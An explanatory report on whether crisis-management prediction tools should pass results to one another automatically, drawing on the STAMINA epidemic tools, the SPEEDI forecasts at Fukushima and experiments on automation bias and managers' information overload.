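# Passing predictions automatically between crisis-management tools to reduce managers' information overload

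## Crisis managers, their prediction tools and the two ways of using them

A *crisis manager* is a person who directs or coordinates the response to an emergency at local, regional or national level. Examples are the fire officer in charge at a burning warehouse and the health official who decides whether a region's hospitals should cancel operations to make room for epidemic patients. Much of what crisis managers need to know concerns the future, and software can predict some of it, such as the height of a river tomorrow or the number of new infections next week. A *tool* is a software system that predicts, warns or advises (European projects often call it a "solution"). A manager may have a dozen tools running at once. Either people must combine the results, or the tools must do so by passing them to one another automatically.

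### Who decides what, and how fast

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review that a group of European academies prepared for the European Commission, defines an emergency as an imminent, serious situation that calls for immediate action. Emergencies recur with some regularity, so professionals can prepare for each type. The review defines a crisis as a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of a society that requires a response under deep uncertainty. A flood on a river that bursts its banks every few years is an emergency, and a model can use records of earlier floods to predict it. The first months of COVID-19 were a crisis, and in January 2020 there were no records of earlier COVID-19 waves to base predictions on.

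Countries organise crisis response differently. In the UK, for example, the emergency services' joint doctrine, JESIP's *Tiers of command* (2022), sets out three levels of command, based on a person's role at the incident rather than their rank. Operational commanders work at or near the scene and direct their own service's crews. Tactical commanders turn the strategy into a plan and coordinate the people and equipment it needs. Strategic commanders set the direction and decide which needs come first when resources run short. Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's guidance on emergencies, adds that control should sit at the lowest practical level and coordination at the highest level necessary. Above all three levels, central government agrees its response to national emergencies in the Cabinet Office briefing rooms (COBR), according to the College of Policing's *Command, control and coordination*.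 In an epidemic, choosing which hospital takes the next ambulance might be an operational decision, moving nurses between hospitals a tactical one, and closing schools a strategic one.

The levels of command start work at different times. Under the JESIP doctrine, the first crews on the scene choose the tactics because no commander has arrived yet, and the tactical commander will probably set priorities before the strategic commander has set a strategy. After that, the pace depends on meetings. The College of Policing's *Initial response* calls for the tactical coordinating group, where the agencies' commanders meet, to convene as early as possible and then at regular intervals. A prediction that arrives too late for one meeting may not be used until the next. Epidemics develop more slowly than fires and leave days or weeks for some decisions, but they last for months and strain every part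 of a country's health service at once.

### The STAMINA tools

STAMINA was an EU-funded project that assembled a set of tools for managing epidemics. It aimed to help national planners and first responders anticipate and respond to pandemics, within countries and across EU borders, according to the European Commission's project summary on CORDIS, *Smart support platform for pandemic prediction and management*. Work began in September 2020, and the second reporting period ended in February 2023 (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*). The partners planned a dozen *trials*, structured exercises in which practitioners use tools in a simulated crisis and observers measure the effects.

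*STAMINA* (Bakalos, Kaselimi and colleagues, 2022) describes the tools as they were when the partners were still testing whether the tools worked together. It identifies who reads the screens and the social-media analysis, but not who reads the output of the seven predictive models or the early warning system. For those, the last column below lists the most plausible readers.

| Tool | What it produces | Who would read it |
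|---|---|---|
| FACS (Flu and Coronavirus Simulator) | Daily infections and hospital admissions in a city or borough, under different restrictions or vaccination plans | Local and regional health authorities |
| CHARM (hospital-ward model) | Intensive-care bed occupancy as wards change their use | Hospital managers, regional health authorities |
| GLEAM (global epidemic model) | Spread of a disease between countries through flights and commuting | National planners |
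| FLEE (population-movement model) | Movements of refugees and displaced people, with an extension to goods | Border and civil-protection authorities |
| BIMS | Occurrence of West Nile virus epidemics, from climate and bird movements | Regional public-health and veterinary services |
| AIR | Excess deaths from antibiotic-resistant infections | Hospital infection specialists, national planners |
| PALMS | Long-term effects of physical activity on health, with a COVID-19 module | Health-policy analysts |
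| Early warning system | Alerts, and forecasts of cases, deaths, hospital patients and intensive-care patients for the next seven days | Duty staff in health authorities |
| Web and social-media analytics | Trends in online discussion, public sentiment, possible signs of an outbreak | National planners, first responders |
| Emergency Map Tool | A country-wide map of current data, with alarms when a figure crosses a set limit | Users across the response, as the main screen |
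| ENGAGE | Incident management and dispatch, hospital availability, patient tracking | Hospital workers, first responders |
| Crisis-management tool | Situation reports, an agenda of decisions, progress of tasks and resources | Senior political leaders and their advisers |

The remaining components are for entering rapid test results, storing data and controlling access to it, or running training exercises. The platform was modular, and no user was meant to use every component. For example, a country without the birds and mosquitoes that carry West Nile virus could leave out the model for that virus.

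Anagnostou, Groen and colleagues (2022), in *FACS-CHARM*, think a single model is unlikely to be able to cover a pandemic, partly because it would become too complex to manage and partly because different questions suit different methods. For example, infection can be modelled well by following individual people through a city, and hospitals by representing queues and beds. Tools outside STAMINA are just as scattered. Gilg, Jadebeck and colleagues (2026), who built a platform for Germany's 400 districts, report in *A full software stack for epidemic disease management* that a substantial proportion of existing forecasting tools cover only isolated parts of the work, often as a fixed dashboard for one disease, and that many disappeared when their project funding ended.

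The STAMINA designers faced the problem of too much information themselves. They wanted as few screens as possible, but judged a single screen impractical for users with such different jobs and settled on five. They put only a summary of the social-media analysis on the map because the full detail made the map harder to use.

### One question, two routes

A *raw output* is a tool's result before any other tool has processed it or combined it with something else. In the first way of using a set of tools like STAMINA's, managers read every raw output and combine the results in their heads. The second way uses *links*, which pass one tool's result to another tool as input without a person re-entering or approving it. The *upstream tool* supplies the result and the *downstream tool* receives it.

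Suppose a regional health director asks on a Monday whether intensive care will be full in three weeks. She has to decide by Wednesday whether her hospitals should cancel scheduled surgery.

Working from raw outputs, she might open the early warning system first. It forecasts the number of intensive-care patients only seven days ahead, two weeks short of what she needs. FACS can forecast daily hospital admissions further ahead, assuming that present restrictions continue. To convert admissions into occupied beds, she has to estimate how many of those patients will need intensive care and how long they will stay there. In the example settings that Anagnostou and colleagues give for CHARM, a COVID-19 patient stays in intensive care for 1 to 80 days, most likely 21. Under those settings, about three in four of the patients who enter today would still occupy a bed in three weeks, so beds can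 go on filling long after daily admissions have levelled off, which is hard to calculate in one's head. She must also allow for accident and surgery patients who need intensive care, and perhaps for signs on social media that people have stopped following the restrictions.

Every step adds to the manager's *cognitive load*, the demand a task places on a person's attention and working memory. If more information arrives than she can process in the time available for the decision, she experiences *information overload*. For complex or long emergencies, the JESIP doctrine provides a multi-agency information cell, a staff team that gathers and analyses information from many sources and produces one common picture for the commanders. People still combine the information, but the commanders who make the decisions don't have to do it themselves.

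When the tools are linked, FACS writes a file of daily COVID-19 arrivals, CHARM uses it to simulate the wards, and the director sees only how many intensive-care beds the region will need in three weeks and how many it has. The predicted need may be a *point forecast*, a single value such as 46 beds, or a *prediction interval*, a range expected to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 35 to 60 beds with 90% probability (these figures are invented). If the region has 50 beds, the point forecast suggests that she can go ahead with surgery, but the interval shows that the wards could well overflow.

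The single result is quicker to read, but it doesn't show whether CHARM has converted surgical and emergency wards into COVID-19 wards, which it does when COVID-19 patients fill more than a set share of their beds. A result of "not full" may therefore depend on the hospitals giving up surgical beds, and she has to decide on Wednesday whether they should. A manager working through the CHARM settings by hand would probably notice this, but might miss it when reading a number on a map.

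*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated result instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It can lead to an *omission error*, which is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a hospital director may not learn that a burst pipe has closed a ward because no tool received the news and she did not ask. It can also lead to a *commission error*, which is acting on a wrong automated result, as when she cancels a month of surgery because somebody typed the wrong infection rate into FACS. A possible precaution is a *confirmation point*, where a chain of tools stops until a named person approves the next step. For example, an epidemiologist might have to approve the FACS curve before CHARM runs. The two tools are then not linked in the strict sense, since a link works without approval. Waiting for approval also uses up some of the time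 saved.

### Sharing, chaining and combining

The word "integration" covers several arrangements that do quite different things to a prediction.

Tools *share* data when they make information available to each other, or to a common display, and leave the recipient to interpret it. The European Crisis Management Platform is a current attempt to do this on a large scale. *An ontology for cross-sectoral crisis management* (Gangemi, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "system of systems". It is meant to connect several systems, including the Early Warning Response System, which EU member states use to inform each other of serious cross-border health threats; EpiPulse Events, the EU disease agency's system for reporting and discussing outbreaks; and the World Health Organization's system for spotting outbreaks in open sources such as the news. Even sharing is hard, partly because organisations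 use different terms. United Nations terminology separates a hazard (a possible source of harm) from a hazardous event (the hazard actually occurring), while the EU regulation on health threats uses "threat" for both. Gangemi and colleagues have built a first prototype of a common formal vocabulary to resolve such differences. Sharing alone doesn't reduce how much a manager has to read, and may well increase it, because data that used to stay in one agency now reach the others too.

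*Chaining* means feeding one tool's prediction into another tool that predicts something different. For example, FACS predicts the number of patients, and CHARM uses that number to work out how many beds they will need. If the FACS prediction is 30% too high, CHARM cannot detect the error and bases its bed numbers on the inflated figure. The same software can be used for both sharing and chaining. STAMINA's tools exchanged most of their data through a message broker, a program that receives results from one tool and delivers them to others. Through the broker, the social-media tool was to send its analytics to the map for people to view, and its signs of possible outbreaks to the early warning system for use in producing alerts.

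*Combining* merges several estimates of the same quantity into a single forecast, called an *ensemble*. STAMINA's early warning system used four types of neural network for its seven-day forecasts, and averaging their four figures for next Monday's intensive-care patients would produce a simple ensemble. The estimates have to concern the same quantity, place and date, so an average of FACS's admissions and CHARM's occupied beds would be meaningless. Combining can also limit the effect of one bad estimate, because the others pull the average back, whereas a chain has no other estimates to offset a bad upstream result.

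### The trade-off

Passing predictions on automatically could save managers time and reading. Gilg and colleagues hold that during COVID-19 every manual step in running models, writing reports and communicating results added avoidable delay. *End-users needs and requirements for tools to support critical infrastructures protection* (2014) had already proposed a service that would work out the consequences of possible decisions, and expected it to relieve decision makers of some of their excess information. But managers answer for their decisions, and with automatic links they may no longer see what those decisions are based on. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) makes it a condition of accountability that emergency managers can inspect and audit a model's output, and each link adds a result that nobody sees unless they choose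 to look. *Assessing machine learning based pandemic crisis prediction*, a European workshop agreement that drew on STAMINA's methods, warns that using a tool in a health crisis it does not support wastes scarce resources and leads to deaths. A manager who sees only the end of a chain may not even know that such a tool is in it. SAPEA wants tools to reduce responders' workload but warns against overconfidence in them. It also notes that time pressure and uncertainty change how people process information and make them prone to bias, so managers who read everything may still miss an error. For example, the health director with twelve screens open on Tuesday night may miss CHARM's assumption about surgical beds even though it is somewhere in front of her.

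## What it costs managers to interpret many outputs themselves

Whether twelve screens are too many for the health director depends on how often they change, how long each takes to read and what else she has to do that evening. She can work out most of this by listing the screens and her other tasks, and timing how long she takes to read each screen.

### Listing the outputs and timing the reading

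The list needs one line for each output rather than each tool, because one tool may produce a map, a graph and a table for three different people. Each line records how often the output changes, who reads it and which decision it serves. Suppose a county's flood control room runs seven models, for rainfall, river levels, a dam, roads, power cuts, shelters and hospitals, and each model produces three outputs every hour. Four of the 21 lines might look like this (all figures in the example are invented):

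| Output | Updates | Reader | Decision it serves | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River level at the town bridge, next 12 hours | Hourly | Tactical commander | Whether to evacuate the riverside streets | 3 minutes |
| Rainfall map, next 6 hours | Hourly | Tactical commander | None directly, but it helps her judge the river forecast | 3 minutes |
| Flooded roads, next 3 hours | Hourly | Tactical commander | Which route the evacuation buses take | 3 minutes |
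| Homes without power, next 24 hours | Hourly | Nobody named | None named | 3 minutes |

The list is useful even before anyone measures how long the reading takes. It shows that nobody reads the power forecast, so the control room can either remove it from the screen or find the person who should be using it.

An exercise should time the people who would read the outputs in a real flood, from when they open an output until they can say what it means for their decision. The model's developer will be much faster than a duty officer at four in the morning, so the developer's times would underestimate the officer's.

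If each output takes three minutes to read and one person reads all 21, she needs 63 minutes for each hourly cycle, so she falls behind even if she does nothing else. If calls and briefings leave her 20 minutes an hour for reading, she can read six outputs and part of a seventh.

Outputs usually arrive at different rates. In that case the reading load is

(f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + … + fₙtₙ) / A

where f is the number of times an output updates per hour, t is the minutes it takes to read, and A is the minutes per hour that the person has for reading. Above 1, she has to skip or skim something. Suppose two of the seven models update hourly and the other five only every six hours. The six hourly outputs take 18 minutes, and the other fifteen take 45 minutes every six hours, or 7.5 minutes an hour on average. If she has 30 minutes an hour, the load is 25.5 / 30 = 0.85, which looks comfortable. But in the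 hour when all seven models update she still faces 63 minutes of reading. Flood models that start from the same weather forecast tend to update together, so the busiest hour matters more than the average.

Three people could split the 21 outputs and spend 21 minutes each, but someone would then need more time to combine what they had read. Many places also don't have three people. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites a finding that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee.

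The obvious weakness of this calculation is that nobody reads everything in full every hour. An experienced officer glances at the river graph, sees that it hasn't changed and moves on to the next screen. Because a full reading would take 63 minutes, she must skip something each hour, but someone would have to observe her at work to find out whether she skips the right things.

### Measuring the load on the reader

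The best-known measure of load is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and her performance (from perfect to failure). In the full version, she also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her load. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight, and the overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15. For example, if she rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs, it adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to her score.

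The questionnaire is cheap, and it picks up strain that an observer can't see. But the manager fills it in afterwards, and one score for a two-hour exercise doesn't show which of the 21 outputs caused the strain. A manager who missed a flood warning without knowing it may also report little strain. Because there is no agreed score at which a person counts as overloaded, the questionnaire is best used to compare the same people with and without some of the outputs.

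A secondary task measures a manager's mental load while she works. She might have to press a button whenever a light comes on, and the slower she responds, the less attention she has to spare. In a control room, the time she takes to answer routine radio calls would be a more natural measure. A secondary task can show which screen slows her down, but it also adds to her load, so lights and buttons can't be used in a real emergency. She may also rightly ignore the light to concentrate on the flood.

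The organisers of an exercise can also plant items in the outputs, such as a sudden rise at one river gauge, and count how many the readers report and how quickly. This comes closest to measuring what matters. However, the organisers can count only misses they thought of in advance, and a handful of planted items in one exercise gives a very rough estimate. The count also doesn't show why a reader didn't report an item. She may never have opened the output, may have misread it, or may have understood it and thought it unimportant. A log of which screens she opened identifies the first cause, and asking her afterwards can help with the others.

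### What managers report

Researchers have asked managers about overload far more often than they have measured it. Greenberg and Anderson describe workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a US policy programme, held with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. In the opening workshops, officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns named the functions that took most of their time and money. Situational awareness (knowing enough about what is happening to make decisions) came up most often, whatever the size of the jurisdiction. A rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise", and others feared that they would misjudge an important sign in that noise and act wrongly or fail to act. Officials from all types of jurisdiction also had systems that couldn't exchange data, so staff had to move between separate screens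 and combine the results by hand.

This is good evidence that managers feel the strain, but nobody timed the work or counted what the managers missed. The fourteen jurisdictions are also unlikely to be typical, because they had joined an initiative to spread AI in emergency management.

*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) reports on three exercises that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran for the US Department of Homeland Security in spring 2025, in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle. The exercises were workshops, not disaster simulations. Emergency managers, firefighters, police, hospital staff and others worked in pairs to identify what made their jobs hard, and facilitators repeatedly asked "why" to find the causes. Participants then designed tools that might help by choosing from cards that described capabilities, screens and controls.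 The exercises focused on mitigation, the slow work of reducing risks before a disaster, so participants did not face the time pressure of a response.

The participants complained that sifting large volumes of data caused cognitive overload, that some areas had too few sensors, and that they could not easily check whether data were accurate. Their 13 designs differ on how to handle overload. A group in Boulder designed a shared store of risk assessments from which users would pull what they needed, because notifications would overwhelm them. A group in Seattle instead wanted software that pushes suggested public warnings to the manager. Betzsold and colleagues favour pushing in their conclusions. Both approaches may be right for different jobs, since a planner has weeks to look for something and an officer issuing a flood warning has minutes. But pushing only the important information requires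 software that can identify it.

Some managers have too little information. The European respondents in *End-users needs and requirements for tools to support critical infrastructures protection* rated most kinds of information about infrastructure as fairly hard to obtain, especially the operating state of privately owned sites and how one failure would affect others during a crisis. Weather data were among the easiest to get, so a control room can have more rainfall maps than its staff can read and still not know whether a pumping station has power. About 40% of respondents used no software to support their decisions.

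### An epidemic exercise with faulty data

In *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022) observed people interpreting information in a simulated epidemic. The 24 participants, who met in The Hague in January 2020, were eleven experienced analysts, ten experienced decision-makers and three students. They worked in three groups, each responsible for one fictional country in a scenario modelled on the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016.

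In each country, the researchers split the case records of the worst-hit district by month and gave each analyst only one month. In Noruwi, for example, the district of Niprusxem had the most cases, 310, but one analyst's file showed it with the fewest, 5. Anyone who merged the group's files would have seen the true figure. The researchers also gave the number of hospital beds to only one member of each group and left that column empty in everyone else's files.

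The analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps, tables or graphs. All three groups noticed that their case files differed, but none corrected the error. Typically, one analyst put a file in a shared folder and everyone else worked from it. One group warned the others about the problem but, like them, still presented the wrong figures. None of the groups found the missing bed numbers.

The decision-makers then joined them and had an hour to decide where to put a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres. Early on, they asked good questions, such as why some areas of the map were empty and whether they could trust the data. The analysts admitted that their files had differed. But when the discussion moved on to where the centres should go, all three groups used the faulty figures.

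Finally, participants chose from summaries of ten new datasets, five that supported their choice of priority district and five that opposed it. On average, they selected 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011, from 17 people). Paulus and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that agrees with what one already believes. In this case, it would have made participants less likely to correct a mistake.

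They blame time pressure and the wish to hand over something presentable. That is plausible, but every group had a deadline, so the experiment can't separate time pressure from other causes such as politeness towards colleagues. Three groups is also a very small sample. The experiment does not show that too much data caused the failure. The researchers had removed columns to avoid overload, and the largest case file had 3,142 rows and four columns, which a spreadsheet can add up quickly.

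### Is volume really the problem?

In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (2002), David Woods, Emily Patterson and Emilie Roth argued that the central difficulty is finding what matters when nobody knows beforehand which data will matter. They also examined the usual explanations, clutter and a shortage of time, which suggest showing less or handing some of the work to software. Finding what matters is hard because the meaning of a figure depends on other figures, on what has just happened and on what the reader is trying to do. People are good at this in ordinary life and can pick out the one relevant thing in a very busy scene.

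A river 20 centimetres above normal is unremarkable on most days, but alarming an hour after the dam's operator has reported a crack. A filter that hides small rises makes the screen easier to read on ordinary days, but it also hides the rise after the crack is reported.

The following exercise could test this argument, though none of the studies above ran it. One group of managers would receive all 21 outputs and another only seven, with the same items planted in the seven that both groups receive. Some items would be visible in a single output, while others would be significant only when a manager compared two outputs. If volume is the main problem, the managers with seven outputs should do better on both kinds of item. If Woods, Patterson and Roth are right, those managers should still miss many of the items that depend on a comparison.

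The 63 minutes are still a hard limit. A county officer working alone can't interpret an output she has no time to open. But if managers have enough time to do the reading and still miss planted items, removing more screens is unlikely to help much. In Japan in March 2011, for example, a forecast that arrived only once an hour failed to guide an evacuation.

### SPEEDI and the Fukushima evacuations

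SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, was a Japanese government system for predicting where radioactive material from a nuclear accident would go. A separate system, ERSS, was meant to supply it with an estimate of how much material a reactor was releasing, which SPEEDI would combine with weather and terrain data to map the doses people might receive.

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March, ERSS could not supply the release estimate for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. SPEEDI's operators followed their procedure for such a case and assumed a tiny standard release, which Bellona (2011), an environmental organisation, gives as one becquerel (one radioactive decay per second). The maps then showed where the plume would travel and which places would receive more than others, but not the actual doses. Someone who later learned the true release could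 scale the map up, multiplying the results by 100 for a leak of 100 becquerels, according to an Associated Press report carried by 6abc, a US television station.

Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* reconstructs what SPEEDI produced and who received it. From 4 p.m. on 11 March, the system produced a routine forecast every hour, at first for an area 25 kilometres square and two hours ahead. The nuclear safety agency's emergency centre, the local response centre and the Nuclear Safety Commission could also order special runs. At 1:42 p.m. on 12 March, shortly before the plant's operators vented gas from reactor 1, the emergency centre had a map that showed the plume heading towards Kamihatori, 5.6 kilometres to the northwest. At 3 p.m. the monitoring post there recorded 1,590 microsieverts an hour. One hour at that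 rate gives a dose about one and a half times the usual annual limit for the public, which is one millisievert. At 6:51 a.m. on 15 March, the centre received a map of the heavy contamination that would reach the area northwest of the plant that evening.

Chino works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the successor to the institute that developed SPEEDI, so he is not neutral. But he compares the forecasts with measurements and reports where they went wrong. The routine forecasts were often one to three hours late, and they failed when there was almost no wind.

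Fukushima's prefectural government received forecasts too. According to the blog Desdemona Despair, SPEEDI's operators e-mailed them every hour from 11:54 p.m. on 12 March because the prefecture's terminal was not working, and the prefecture deleted everything that arrived before about 9 a.m. on 16 March.

None of this guided the evacuations. The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012) recounts that the government did not publish the forecasts in the early days, and that some people fled to places with more radiation than the ones they had left. Kazushige Takahashi, 52, was among those whom the evacuation orders sent toward the plume. He says in *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* that he had assumed officials would issue instructions if there was any danger.

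The evacuation rules referred to doses, but SPEEDI's maps contained none that officials could compare with the rules. According to Isotope News (2014), the government didn't use the forecasts for this reason, and published them late for fear of causing panic. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, dismissed the forecasts as "a mere weather report", according to Bellona. SPEEDI's operators replied that he had misunderstood the system's purpose. The government later conceded in a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it should have used the forecasts as a guide and published them from the start.

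The number of forecasts can't have been the main obstacle. At three minutes each, the routine forecasts would have taken up one-twentieth of an official's time. The officials were dealing with both exploding reactors and a tsunami, so they may well have been overloaded, but a shorter list of outputs would not have made a map without doses any easier to use. Fear of panic was a separate problem that no display would have solved. The forecasts did influence a decision that needed only a direction. The local response centre received a map at 2:32 a.m. on 15 March for planning where to measure radiation, and Chino cites the science ministry's statement that the forecast allowed it to send a monitoring team straight to the contaminated area in the northwest.

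The official inquiries drew different lessons from this. The government's investigation committee and an independent commission both concluded that the authorities should have used SPEEDI in the evacuations. The parliamentary commission thought such forecasts had limited value for evacuation decisions and wanted better radiation monitoring instead.

Japan's new regulator took the second view. Its guidelines of February 2013 reduced SPEEDI's forecasts to "reference information", but some local governments kept basing their evacuation plans on them, according to Kawada's *SPEEDI radiation forecasting dropped by NRA as primary alert system*. On 8 October 2014 the regulator ruled out using the forecasts for evacuation decisions during an emergency. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's notice on the operation of SPEEDI, *緊急時迅速放射能影響予測ネットワークシステム(SPEEDI)の運用について* (2014), explains that nobody can know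 when a damaged plant will release radioactive material, or how much, and that weather forecasts are always uncertain, so decisions based on SPEEDI could increase people's exposure. Under the guidelines, people within 5 kilometres of a severe accident leave at once. Those between 5 and 30 kilometres away stay indoors until measurements show whether they should leave. The regulator also began installing a system to show officials the measurements on screen as they came in, according to *Major budget cut planned for radiation forecasting tool for nuclear accidents*.

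This spares officials a difficult interpretation during a crisis, because the regulator has done much of it in advance. But the rule ignores the wind and depends on measurements arriving in time. In 2011, systematic monitoring began only on 15 March, after the venting and the first explosions. Chino would combine measurements with forecasts, using the few available measurements to turn a relative map into estimated doses. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* summarises a session at which experts also favoured using the two together.

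### What raw outputs give the reader

A person can use part of a result when the rest is missing. An official with the SPEEDI map could have told people not to flee northwest, even though the map gave no doses. But a simple downstream tool that compared each village's dose with the evacuation limit would have treated the assumed one becquerel as the actual release and marked every village as safe.

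Raw outputs also show gaps and disagreements. The decision-makers in the Hague experiment asked about the empty areas because they could see them on the map. If the river model and the dam model predict different water levels for tomorrow, a commander who sees both knows that at least one is wrong and can call the dam. If she saw only one final figure, she would have no reason to call. She may also know things that are missing from the models' data, for example that the council removed the flood barrier for repairs last week.

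Regular reading also keeps people in practice. In exercises that Betzsold and colleagues ran, participants expected staff to be reluctant to use a tool they saw only during emergencies, and some feared that technology would turn them from practitioners into technicians. That fear is an opinion rather than a finding, but it bears on how automatic results affect judgment. Experimenters have studied such effects directly, including automation bias.

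These advantages depend on people acting on what they notice. The analysts in The Hague saw that their files disagreed and still put the wrong numbers on the map. None of the groups managed to merge the files in two and a half hours, which software does in seconds. The people in the room did readily ask why part of the map was empty, though.

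## How automatically supplied results change people's judgment

A finished bed forecast has no empty areas, so a health director has less reason to ask questions about it than the decision-makers in The Hague had about their patchy map. Whether she asks also depends partly on her experience with the forecast. If it has been right every week since September, she will probably stop opening the FACS curve behind it, and in most weeks that will do no harm.

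### How the bias arises

Automation bias usually starts when people check less. Comparing a forecast with the ward reports takes effort, and after a run of correct forecasts that effort seems wasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people's preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

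People become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones draw their attention away from the automated one, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Crisis managers have to divide their attention like this for most of a crisis, which is also the main reason for linking their tools.

People who have accepted a result also give less weight to evidence against it. If the forecast shows spare beds and a head nurse phones to say that her unit is full, a director who has accepted the forecast may assume the problem is local. The director may also misremember what she checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. Asking managers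 after an exercise whether they checked a result is therefore unreliable.

The manager also gradually loses the knowledge she would need to take over. If CHARM stops working, she has to know roughly how many patients are in intensive care, how long they stay and which wards have already changed their use. If she has read only the final number, she has to learn this during the failure, whereas working it out by hand every week would have taught her most of it.

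### Telling bias from justified reliance

Accepting a result without checking it isn't always a mistake. To judge how a manager uses a tool, one needs to know both whether she accepted its results and whether the results were right:

| | Manager accepts the result | Manager rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Justified reliance | Unjustified distrust, often called *algorithm aversion* |
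| **Tool is wrong** | Commission error, possibly from automation bias | Justified rejection |

The table also covers omission errors if a lack of output counts as a result. A warning system that displays nothing in effect indicates that there is no problem, and a manager who looks no further has accepted that result.

Suppose three directors each receive 100 bed forecasts, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong (the figures are invented):

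| | Right forecasts accepted | Wrong forecasts accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |
| Director B | 86 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 93 |
| Director C | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50 |

Director A accepts every forecast and never notices an error, but she does almost as well as Director B, who checks them. Director C is sceptical but does far worse than either, because she rejects right and wrong forecasts equally often. Only Director B can tell good forecasts from bad ones. Her acceptance rate of 89% wouldn't reveal this, since a director who accepted 89% of forecasts at random would have the same rate.

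Whether Director A should check more forecasts depends on how long checking takes and what she is deciding. If one forecast in ten is wrong and a 20-minute check catches half of the wrong ones, she will find an average of one error per 20 checks, or nearly seven hours of work. That time is well spent if she is deciding whether to cancel a month of surgery, but not if she is ordering gloves. It is also unfair to call her biased if she had no way of discovering the error. The term fits best when contrary evidence was easily available and she didn't look at it or didn't act on it.

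### An imperfect aid and perfect gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automated prompts in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes how 80 students performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that displayed a prompt when they needed to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

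Out of 100 events, the automated aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A warning that a tool makes mistakes may therefore change what people believe about the tool without making them check it. Both groups rated the tasks as equally difficult, and students with the aid followed the moving target no better than students without it, so the prompts had not freed much attention for other work.

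Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they responded correctly to about 11 more than the other group. On the 12 where it failed, they responded correctly to about 6 fewer. These figures allow a rough calculation of how often an aid can fail before it does more harm than good. Each event with a correct prompt brought a gain of 11.18 / 88 = 0.127 correct responses, and each faulty one a loss of 6.19 / 12 = 0.516. The gains and losses balance when the share of faulty events is

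0.127 / (0.127 + 0.516) ≈ 20%

This assumes that all events matter equally and that people would not check an unreliable aid more often. If each faulty event did ten times as much damage, the share would drop to about 2.4%. In a crisis, the faulty forecast may well be the one for the week when the wards overflow, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a link is safe.

Professionals make such errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flights of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

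### Reporting a condition or giving an instruction

A linked set of tools could show the health director a prediction that the region will need 46 intensive-care beds, or an instruction to cancel surgery. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested a similar difference in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, with 27 pilots who each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a *status display*, which showed the icing condition, nine had a *command display*, which showed them what to do, and nine had no aid.

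Both status and command displays helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots handled icing worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This experiment is probably the most useful one for someone designing a link between tools, but it doesn't quite compare raw outputs with finished conclusions, because the icing system had already interpreted its data before the status display showed a result. A bed forecast from FACS and CHARM is also a status, since the tools have done the analysis and left the choice of action to the director. The pilots with no aid were closer to a manager working from raw outputs, and they did better than both other groups when the aid was wrong. Leaving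 the decision to the manager therefore reduces the damage from a wrong result but doesn't remove it. Nine pilots in a group is too few to say how large the difference would be elsewhere.

The finding about unfamiliar conditions matters more in a crisis than in a routine emergency. A flood manager who has seen the river rise twenty times can tell when a forecast looks odd. In the first months of a new disease, nobody has that experience, and the models are also most likely to be wrong.

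### More automation, and worse performance when it fails

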